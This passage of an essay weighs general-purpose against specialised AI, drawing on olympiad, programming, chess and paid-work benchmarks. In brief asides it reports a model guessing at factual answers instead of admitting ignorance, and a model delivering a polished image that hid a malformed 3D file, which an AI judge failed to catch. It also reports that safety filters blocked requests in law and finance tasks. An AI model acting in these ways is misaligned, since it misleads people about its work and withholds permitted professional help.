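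Goldfeder and colleagues answer, as Kelly did in 2017, that time and memory are limited in practice. A person with a pencil and enough paper could follow a chess engine's instructions and play exactly as well as it does. But if the engine examines a million positions a second and the person needs a minute for each, one second of the engine's computation would take the person almost two years of work without sleep. At that rate the person could not finish a typical game in a lifetime, so being able to match the engine in theory is of little practical use.

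There is also a difference between running a program and learning one. A Turing machine can compute any computable pattern if given the right program. Putnam's argument shows that any learner that has to work out patterns from examples will fail to learn some computable pattern, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Hassabis is right about "learning anything computable" if learning includes being given the program, but no machine can discover every computable pattern from observation, and presumably no brain can either.

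Today's AI models may not be Turing machines, even in the approximate sense. Goldblum and colleagues, who otherwise favor general learners, note that the standard language model design does a fixed amount of computation per step and can take in only a limited length of text at once. It therefore can't run every program, even when it writes out its reasoning, and it has failed at some simple problems that require a procedure to call itself. They suggest giving such models extra memory and letting them compute for longer on harder problems.

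The appeal to Turing machines also proves too much. David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, pointed out in a conversation with Pinker that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer, yet nobody would call the chip generally intelligent. If a brain has something that the chip lacks, it must be something other than universality in Turing's sense.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

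Deutsch believes that people are universal in a different sense. He calls them universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be explained. This is a stronger claim about humans than Hassabis's, and nearly the opposite of LeCun's.

In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted and transcribed by Walker, Deutsch argued that artificial general intelligence must be possible. A universal computer can carry out any computation that a physical object can, and a brain is a physical object, so some program exists that would do whatever a brain does. He added that a universal computer can be programmed to speak any language but doesn't come with any languages built in. He thought the difficult part was creating the knowledge needed to write the program, and he saw no sign that anybody was close.

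Deutsch also thinks a mind should have no fixed boundaries, because any system confined to one field eventually gets stuck. In his view, every problem sooner or later requires knowledge from an unexpected field. If someone in 1900 had asked what people would need to know to generate plenty of electricity in 2000, nobody would have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom. A machine limited to the subjects that seemed relevant in 1900 would never have invented nuclear power.

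The uranium example is a good argument for breadth, because people can't list in advance the subjects that a problem will turn out to involve. But it doesn't establish that any mind is universal, since physicists needed to be able to consider uranium and many other things, but not to consider everything. Deutsch also says that he is a computer program. If so, Putnam's construction applies to him, and there is some pattern of bits that he would never learn to predict. He could reply that explaining is more than predicting the next bit, since scientists invent theories, build instruments and choose what to look at, whereas Putnam's learner only watches. That may be right, but there are no comparable theorems about explainers.

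Pinker conceded more in this conversation than in his interviews. He agreed that a universal Turing machine could in theory converse in any language, solve physics problems, drive a car and change a baby. This contradicts his earlier claim that AGI is an incoherent idea, since an incoherent machine would be impossible even in theory. His remaining objections were practical. He repeated that knowledge has to come from experiments, and Deutsch agreed. Pinker also thought specialisation was so much more efficient that nobody had a good reason to want one system for everything, and he doubted it made sense to hope ChatGPT would eventually drive.

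Deutsch answered with the example of washing machines. Half a century earlier, engineers built a special circuit for each model that could only run a washing machine. Then general-purpose chips became so cheap that programming one cost less than designing a new circuit. Pinker replied that nobody should try to play video games on a washing machine's chip. Deutsch accepted that people will always want specialised hardware for things like graphics, but thought the underlying computation might well be general.

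## Evidence from contests between general and specialised systems

Kelly claimed, without exceptions, that no "general multi-purpose unit" can outperform specialised ones (reading 5). Pinker came close to this rule when he told Deutsch that specialisation was too efficient for anyone to want one system for everything. Companies and researchers have now given both kinds of system the same tasks in mathematics, programming and chess, and each kind has sometimes done better.

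### The argument from a fixed budget

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for the rule in detail under the heading "Why Specialization Wins". They say that a neural network can't use the same computing power and adjustable numbers for two different tasks, much as they argue about energy. They compare this with biology, where a species with traits for many habitats never has the ideal combination for any one of them, and with markets, where firms that fall below the required standard disappear. They expect buyers to pass over AI models that are too expensive or too inaccurate in the fields that matter to them.

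They don't expect better methods to change this, because the builder of a specialised system can use the same methods and put all the gain into one task. They accept the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. In their view, engineers will need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts protein shapes, but the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

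When two teams have the same budget, the argument is hard to fault for a single task. A team that cares only about that task could always build the same general system as its rival and use it for that task alone, so its best option is at least as good. The example below uses invented numbers to show what happens when the budgets differ.

Suppose each of ten skills takes 100 units of effort to learn, with 80 spent on knowledge that all ten share, such as how to follow instructions, and 20 on knowledge specific to that skill. Ten specialised systems need 1,000 units in total because each learns the shared part separately. One general system learns the shared part once, so it needs 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 units. If the skills share nothing, the general system also needs 1,000 units.

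A cheaper system isn't necessarily better. A team with 280 units that wanted only one skill could spend 80 on the shared knowledge and 200 on the skill, ten times as much as the general system spends on it. But suppose the customers for each skill will pay only 90 units. The builder of a specialised system spends 80 on shared knowledge and has 10 left for the skill. The builder of a general system collects 900 units from all ten groups of customers, spends the same 80, and has 82 left for each skill. The general system should then beat each specialised system at the specialised system's own skill.

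This advantage shrinks if skills interfere with one another during training, as Goldfeder and colleagues warn they can. Ten skills make 45 pairs, so if preventing interference took 16 units per pair, the total of 720 units would cancel the whole saving.

Whether Kelly's rule holds therefore depends on how much different skills share and who pays for them. Skills share a lot in Epoch's deep world, where one underlying ability governs most tasks. They share little in the contingent world, so specialised systems should win more often there.

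### The mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school pupils. Contestants attempt six hard problems over two days, in sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42.

In 2024, the best-known machine entry in the International Mathematical Olympiad was a pair of specialised systems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems, and AlphaProof taught itself to prove statements in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that Lean was used because language models reason in ordinary prose, which is hard to verify. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the pair scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, and solved a problem that only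 five human contestants had solved. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

A year later, general models beat that score. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 points in 2025 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a variant of its general-purpose model, which worked from the problems in ordinary language. Google DeepMind (2025) contrasts this with the pair of specialised systems it used the year before. Not every general model did as well in 2025. *MathArena* (2025), which covers tests of models on newly published competition problems, reports scores below 40% on that year's olympiad. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the strongest models in those tests.

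In July 2026, two Chinese companies reported perfect olympiad scores for their AI systems. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) identifies the systems as Huawei's Celia and dots.note-3.0 from Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, and reports that the olympiad's organisers graded both. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. The companies received the problems after the pupils had finished, and according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human help. An investor, Deedy Das, reported perfect scores for four more systems, but AI agents graded those.

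One of Das's four systems came from Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics. It scored a perfect 42, as did general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so we can no longer use the olympiad to determine which kind of system is better at mathematics. We also can't tell from a perfect score how much of a general model's training went into olympiad problems.

The makers of Cline, a programming assistant, looked instead for the cheapest way to win a gold medal. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) describes giving eight language models the 2026 problems with a single instruction, no internet access and no tool except one for submitting an answer. The table shows five of the eight, along with the median human contestant.

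| Contestant | Score out of 42 | Cost of the whole paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 16 | $0.23 |
| Median human | 16 | |

The threshold for gold was 29 points. According to Cline, DeepSeek V4 Flash had no special olympiad training, yet it scored two points more than the specialised pair did in 2024. The comparison favours the language models, because Cline's team made several attempts with each model and kept the best score on each problem, which human contestants may not do. Other language models graded the proofs, the prices cover only the best runs, and the two years' problems differed. Even so, Kelly's rule as he worded it is hard to reconcile with a general model that costs 12 cents an attempt and comes anywhere near a purpose-built system from two years earlier.

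### Programming contests

The olympiad results compare systems of different ages from different makers. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison between a general model, a specialised version of the same model and a newer general model, all made by OpenAI. The general model, o1, was the first that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Engineers built the specialised version, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the mathematics contest. They trained o1 further on hard programming problems and designed a procedure for choosing among its answers. The newer general model, o3, had more training in reasoning but no hand-designed contest procedure.

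OpenAI simulated contests on CodeForces, a website where programmers compete and earn ratings.

| System | CodeForces rating | Share of competitors it beat |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, also discarding programs that fail the sample tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points. Most of that gain came from how engineers chose among its answers, since extra training alone added only 134 points. This is the closest thing here to a fair comparison, because both systems began as the same model. The next general model then scored 510 points higher than the specialised one.

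The two systems ranked in the same order on the contest itself. At the IOI in 2024, o1-ioi had the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. It wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, ran them on test inputs that it had also written, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, and submitted the most promising. It scored 213 out of 600, about the middle of the field. Picking its 50 submissions per problem at random would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems with the same submission limit, and o3 scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360. It needed only about 1,000 candidates per problem, and the engineers submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation.

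On some problems, o3 wrote a slow, simple program that was almost certainly correct, then checked its fast program against it. OpenAI's engineers had designed a procedure for the specialised system, o1-ioi, to catch errors by comparing programs. o3 learned to do something similar through further training, without anyone designing the procedure.

These results call for caution because OpenAI tested its own models and o3 attempted the IOI problems after the event. However, OpenAI says that the contest took place after o3's training data ended and that a search found no leaked problems. OpenAI also used far more computing power to train o3 than to train o1. An advocate of specialisation could fairly reply that a version of o3 tuned for contests would beat plain o3. That is probably true, but it changes Kelly's rule from saying that a general system never beats a specialised one to saying that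 it rarely beats a specialised one of the same age and cost.

Contest-specific engineering still helps. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Their procedure, much like the one for o1-ioi, has the model generate many programs, then groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and rations the submissions. People designed this procedure using their knowledge of how the contest works.

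### Where specialised systems still win

Chess is the clearest case for Kelly. Players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict their results against each other. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. The strongest language model tested in *LLM CHESS* (2025), a version of o3, reached only about 758, a little above the average player's rating, even though the same model family had beaten 99.8% of competitive programmers.

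Newer models are much better at chess. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, tested several models, each in 32 games against eight chess engines of varying strength. The models' ratings are on the scale used by the website Lichess, so they are not directly comparable with the older figure of 758.

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, limited to 3,000 positions per move | 2838 |
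| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN, a small chess system | 2697 |
| Median FIDE master | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |

Gemini would beat most people who play chess online, but it is well short of master level. Stockfish, a free chess engine, is much stronger even when limited to examining 3,000 positions, which takes an ordinary laptop a small fraction of a second. Its rating under that limit implies that it would score about 97% against Gemini. Estimates over 32 games are rough, but the gap is far too wide for chance to explain. Bhaskar and colleagues played so few games because a single game by GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15, so Stockfish is also much cheaper for this task.

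Specialisation alone doesn't guarantee a win. The same researchers also tested C1-4B, a small language model trained specifically to reason about chess. It lost all 32 games, so a general model that had never concentrated on chess would probably have beaten it easily. Specialised systems win at chess when they have a good method, such as searching ahead through many positions.

QUEEN, built by Bhaskar and colleagues, both plays chess and explains its moves, but general models have an advantage at explaining. When explanations were scored from 1 to 5 for how accurately they used chess ideas such as forks and pins, QUEEN scored 2.76 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge and may have favoured its own style, but the researchers accept that QUEEN is weak at this. The specialised system is still the better choice for finding the best move, though a player who wants to know why the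 move is good may prefer the general one.

The other standard example is protein structure. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a complicated shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the order of the molecules. AlphaFold, a specialised system from DeepMind, did this far more accurately than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute its success to design and training aimed at this one problem. They think it very unlikely that a machine that could both predict protein structures and fold laundry would beat a specialised system at either task.

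The AlphaFold case is weaker evidence than chess because it isn't a contest between a general and a specialised system. Goldfeder and colleagues report no general model's score on the same proteins, so AlphaFold's record shows what specialisation achieved but not how much worse a general model would do. Their expectation is still reasonable, because knowing how to write essays and prove theorems probably helps very little with the geometry of a folded chain. The shared part of the effort in the worked example would therefore be small.

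### What a run of victories leaves out

Kelly stated his rule without exceptions, so a single fair counterexample would refute it, and the programming results come close to being one. The opposite claim, that some general system is best at everything, also allows no exceptions, and the chess results refute it for the models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested. No number of gold medals could establish that claim, because there would always be another task on which nobody had compared the systems.

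The tasks with contests are also an unusual sample. Mathematics, programming and chess have exact rules and answers that a judge or a program can check quickly, so it is easy to train a machine on them by rewarding success. Tasks such as calming a frightened patient have no comparable contests. In 2018 Pinker expected AI to do well under conditions close to these, but only where no abstract reasoning was needed, and olympiad mathematics needs a lot of it. Companies also have more reason to announce a perfect score than a poor one, so the published results probably make their models look better than they are.

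A language model can lose to a chess engine and still be general-purpose AI. Gemini's rating of 2201 is more than competent for a model that wasn't built to play chess.

### When a general model calls a specialised one

If its operator gives it access to Stockfish, a general model can play chess by passing the position to the engine and reporting the answer. As long as it does so reliably, the pair plays as well as the engine alone and can do many other things. Kelly's rule is still true of the parts, since Stockfish makes the moves, but a customer's only remaining reasons to prefer the engine alone are that it costs less and responds faster.

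Builders can also join the two kinds of system more closely. QUEEN combines a small general language model with a chess network called Leela, through added connections that let the language model read Leela's internal signals. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained these connections with questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check. They then trained QUEEN on about 8,600 usable example explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $650. Over seven further rounds of training on its own improved analyses, QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, more than 600 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's. When the researchers removed Leela and gave the language model a written list of the pieces instead, its estimated rating after training on the GPT-5.6 Sol examples was 514, no better than C1-4B's. QUEEN's strength at chess therefore depended on its specialised part.

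Search can also help a language model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites research in which a language model combined with a search procedure reached grandmaster level at chess while examining about as few positions as a human would.

Some tools that help a general model are not specialised systems. Anthropic tested its general model Claude Opus 5 on reading unusual scientific and financial charts. The model got 29.6% right from the image alone and 83.0% when it could also crop the image and write and run programs to analyse it. When it wrote code to reproduce an industrial part from pictures, tools raised the overlap between its shape and the real one from 0.366 to 0.821, where 1 is a perfect match. Neither a cropping tool nor standard programming software can do these tasks alone, so the skill came from the model, and the tools let it look more closely and check its work. On questions about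 long professional documents, similar tools raised the score only from 83.4% to 85.5%.

Kelly predicted that engineers would combine different modes of thinking in this way to make "complex societies of mind", some of which would solve problems that people can't. A language model with a chess engine and a protein predictor fits that description well. But Kelly, who takes the phrase from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, says that human minds are societies too, made up of deduction, spatial logic, several kinds of memory and more. As with Pinker's gadgets, a system made of distinct parts can still have a wide range of abilities, so the combination supports Kelly's picture of how minds are built and also counts as general-purpose AI.

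Goldfeder and colleagues go further and look for specialists inside a single model. Many language models send each word fragment through only some of their adjustable numbers, and they take this routing as a sign that breadth requires internal specialisation. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model with the 12-cent medal, has 284 billion adjustable numbers and uses about 13 billion of them at a time. On their account, it is more a collection of specialists than a generalist. Their position is very hard to test, because they can reclassify any general model that wins a contest as specialised on the inside. It also allows most of what Kelly's rule seemed to forbid, since one company can still train and sell the whole collection as a single product.

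A more practical difference is who has to make the specialised part. o3 wrote simpler programs to check its own against, and Claude Opus 5 wrote code to measure a chart, so both general models made their own tools during the task. AlphaFold, by contrast, needed a team of researchers, a purpose-built design and training on protein data. A general model that can call on AlphaFold gains its skill at predicting protein structures, but only because those researchers had already built it.

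## Evidence from broad tests and paid work

Kelly said that no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does, and he is still right. No language model can cook dinner or carry a sofa upstairs. Reading 4 is the stronger claim that no system is even competent across the range of things people do. Medals in mathematics and programming can't settle whether that is true, because they cover a small part of that range. A better test compares one system with professionals across many kinds of work.

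### One model's scores

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a good candidate. It ranks first on the combined index in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The scores in the table are Anthropic's own, as reported in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

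| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 | Operate ordinary computer programs | 89.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer very hard questions from many academic subjects | 74.2% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Carry out programming jobs by itself | 69.9% |
| RoboDojo | Control a simulated robot with two arms | 64.9% |
| AutomationBench | Complete business workflows | 51.4% |

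The robot score is the most surprising. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6% on the same test. According to Hindustan Times, the new model beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots.

The percentages can't be compared between rows, because a score of 89% on one test and 51% on another may only mean that the second test is harder. Fable 5.2's lowest score in the table is close to the best rival score on the same test in Anthropic's comparison, 53.9% by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On programming, Fable scored 69.9% and Gemini 61.2%. Which model is better therefore depends on whether a customer needs programming or office workflows.

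Even a new version of the same product isn't always better than the old one at everything. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the combined index, but Artificial Analysis found that it scored three points lower on programming. Most of that drop came from one test, on which the new model more often left key facts out of its answers.

GPT-6.2 Astra also has an odd combination of strengths and weaknesses. It leads every other model at building interactive 3D scenes and at a set of basic robotics tasks, and only Fable 5.2 beats it on factual knowledge. But when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question, it guesses 59% of the time instead of saying so. We wouldn't call a person who knew that much and guessed that often a specialist.

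### The software around the model

A score also depends on the harness, the program that feeds information to the model and carries out its actions. The clearest example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 65.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. It also reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, an earlier version of the computer-use test, with partial credit for partly finished tasks.

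GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness used. The test puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what the goal is and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, got 62.7% with its standard harness, in which the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. It got 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own method of managing what the model can see of its earlier work. OpenAI says that the harnesses differ in two settings and that neither change specifically targets this test.

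The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models. A customer who buys the model along with OpenAI's software may get something closer to 99.9%. People also do much better at a long task with a good filing system, and we don't usually attribute their intelligence to the filing system. But the 37-point gap is a reason not to treat any single score as a fixed property of the model.

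General-purpose AI doesn't require equal competence at every task, so this unevenness doesn't count against it. The unevenness also fits Kelly's view that intelligence has many dimensions, because a single number would hide the difference between a model that is better at mathematics and one that is better at exam questions. Kelly and his opponents disagree instead about whether having many dimensions keeps any system from being good along most of them.

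### Does the "idiot savant" description still hold?

In 2018, Pinker wrote that AI succeeded only under five conditions. FrontierMath contradicts one of them, that the task needs no abstract reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 contradicts two more, well-defined inputs and an immediate measure of success. The model gets no instructions, and rewards are so sparse that it often can't tell whether a move was good.

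The other two conditions, an unchanging environment and gigantic training data, are harder to dismiss. A game responds to the player's moves, but its rules don't change halfway through, so these tests are weak evidence about settings that do change. Language models also still learn from gigantic quantities of data, but the data no longer has to be about the task. Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, describes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* how he asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to light each key and take input from the knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked the first time.

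Pinker's savant also had a brittle command of its subject and could do little else. Models are still somewhat brittle, as the 59% guessing rate shows, but many of their gaps don't last. On a test of converting string quartet scores, where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship, scored 0.84.

If models were collections of savant skills, we might expect progress to come in sudden jumps, one narrow skill at a time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for such jumps in over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. It found little evidence of "crashing waves", or abrupt gains on narrow sets of tasks, and much more of "rising tides", or gradual gains across many tasks at once. The sample favours the models because it includes only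 text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, but the gains within it were much broader and more gradual than we would expect from a collection of savant skills.

### Two tests of paid work

Most benchmarks compare AI systems with each other, but two tests compare them directly with professionals, and the results look contradictory.

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, including nurses, journalists and software engineers, in the nine industries that contribute most to America's gross domestic product. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that experienced professionals compare a report by an AI model with one by another professional and choose the better one. One task was to map the competitors in the last-mile delivery business for an investment bank. The model's score is its average win rate across all 44 occupations.

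The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses whole freelance projects instead. The researchers collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video animation and game development, and more than 6,000 hours of professional labour, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *AI打工大排行*. The model gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good.

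OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 70.9% on GDPval, according to XAGI Labs' *GPT-5.2 (Instant/Thinking/Pro)*, a blog post that relays the company's figures. It scored 2.5% on the RLI, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. So the model roughly matched professionals on one test and scored near zero on the other.

Newer models have done far better on the RLI. Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. In the 10 November ranking, which Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reproduces, Fable 5.2 leads with 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. GDPval has no comparable recent figure. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal successor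 with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports only that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor on GDPval v2.

### Why the two tests disagree

Part of the explanation is that the tests require different kinds of output. GDPval mostly requires documents, which are what language models produce best. The RLI requires 3D models, floor plans, edited video and sound, in 72 file types, and the model has to make many of them with professional software. One client wanted a new 3D model and photorealistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety still called it unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude.

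The other part is that a project has to be right in many places at once. Suppose a project has 20 parts, a client rejects it if any part is wrong, and the model gets each part right independently of the others. A model that is right 83% of the time on each part will finish only 2.4% of projects, while one that is right 96% of the time will finish 44%. These completion rates are close to the best RLI scores of October 2025 and November 2026. Real projects aren't this tidy, but the example shows how a model can be fairly good at every part of a job and still rarely finish the whole job, and how a moderate gain in reliability can produce a much larger gain in finished work.

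This explanation fits the kinds of project on which models succeed. Models do best at making sound effects, logos and advertisements, writing reports, and finding and organising data. They do worst when many files must be consistent with one another, as when a 3D model of a house must be correct from every side. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate didn't fall as the human's working time rose, although longer programming tasks are usually harder for models. The models it tested in July couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but they took minutes to make some digital art that takes a person hours.

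AI also had trouble evaluating the work. The Center built an automated judge, adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models, and then used it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans had passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge had to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this. Anyone who relies on one AI system to check another should probably keep this example in mind.

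### Competent by whose standard?

For each project, the RLI compares Fable 5.2's work with that of a different freelancer who does that kind of work for a living. Against that standard the model scores 41.3%, so clients would still reject most of its projects, which seems compatible with reading 4. But the freelancers would probably struggle outside their own fields too. The ring designer would probably do a poor job of the animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and few animators can draw a floor plan to scale. Nobody has put a single person through all 240 projects, but it is hard to believe that anyone would pass 99 of them (41.3%) in the 24 hours allowed for each. On this test, the model's range is very likely wider than any human's, although it is still worse than the specialist in most fields.

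The RLI also makes machines look more capable in some ways, because it leaves out manual work, conversations with clients and jobs that run for months. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the RLI, GDPval and a third test. They expect models that improve on all three to become more useful in practice, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that a model could take over a whole profession.

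To test models on something closer to a real job, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave them tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would mark a colleague's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the marking criteria on average. The following month, Epoch repeated the tests with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though two of them have the highest values on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

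Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can look so much better than this. Test-makers often set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones rather than from people. They prefer tasks that are easy to mark. And developers sometimes train models for the test, much as schools coach pupils for college entrance exams.

The research firm SemiAnalysis objects to the choice of work in tests like GDPval. Its *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that AI will earn its first trillion dollars in a few fields where expensive models are worth paying for, so a test that samples the whole economy measures the wrong thing. The firm's own test, also called GDPx, covers eleven such fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. The best model when the test launched scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports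 that every model scored zero in law and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, where the model had to find what it needed among thousands of files.

Some of these low scores reflect safety filters more than ability. Anthropic and OpenAI both fit their models with filters that block certain requests, and SemiAnalysis thinks these held back Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without the three fields in which the filters operated, GPT-6 Astra would have come first instead of third. GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead when SemiAnalysis tested the November models, but the firm's *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering.

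Whether reading 4 is false therefore depends on what "competent" means. If it means working well enough that a demanding employer would keep the worker on without supervision, no current model is competent across the range of office work, and perhaps not in any large part of it. If it means doing a usable job on a wide variety of tasks, with someone checking the results, the best models are already competent. The European Union's definition of general-purpose AI requires only the weaker standard, and so does the Swiss-army knife that Kelly conceded.

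Adoption figures are weak evidence of how capable or general AI is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the adoption of generative AI at close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. A great many people clearly find the models worth using. But people will use a tool that is often wrong if it is cheap and its mistakes are easy to spot, as with a first draft of an email. They may also avoid a competent tool because of habit or professional rules. And a figure for the whole population doesn't show whether a system helps a little in every occupation or enormously in three.

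### What breadth proves

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. Two of the four are philosophers, one is a computer scientist and one is a linguist. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems that are generally intelligent.

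Chen and colleagues' argument depends on applying the same standard to machines as to people. We don't expect a person to be perfect, know every subject or outperform everyone else before we credit them with general intelligence, so we shouldn't expect this of a machine. General intelligence requires enough breadth and depth across many domains. We judge this in people by collecting evidence, and Erika Johnson, of the University of California, San Diego, describes the commentary's three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctorate-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two.

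This is a sensible way to argue, but the evidence for the expert tier was uneven when they published it. Models had already won olympiad gold medals, but practical reasoning is much harder to assess, and the highest RLI score before July was 4.17%. They could fairly reply that most generally intelligent people would also fail at 3D jewellery design. That reply works against anyone who uses the RLI to deny that models have general intelligence, but less well against Epoch's results, because Epoch's tasks are ordinary office work that a new employee could learn.

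The commentary doesn't really answer Kelly and Pinker, because it starts by assuming that humans have general intelligence, and Kelly's second counter-claim was that humans don't have general-purpose minds either. Chen and colleagues call the view that nobody has general intelligence "coherent and philosophically interesting", but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. Kelly and Pinker usually use "general" to mean able to solve any problem whatever. Neither people nor machines have general intelligence in that sense, and the commentary doesn't dispute this. People do have it in the sense Chen and colleagues use, and their case that machines have it too is at least respectable.

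They make a stronger case when they criticise "hypotheses that retreat before each new success". Pinker's descriptions of AI have retreated in this way. In 2018 he described it as a savant that could do one thing, and in 2026 as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others. But he has not had to revise his denial that any system could be omniscient, and no benchmark result could force him to.

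One objection to the commentary is that "human-level intelligence" covers many related abilities, so AI may have it for some purposes and not for others, just as a city is better than a village for some purposes and not for others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argued something close to this, and the profiles of the November models support it. Chen and colleagues can accept most of this objection, since they allow that general intelligence comes in degrees, but it makes their single "yes" look less informative.

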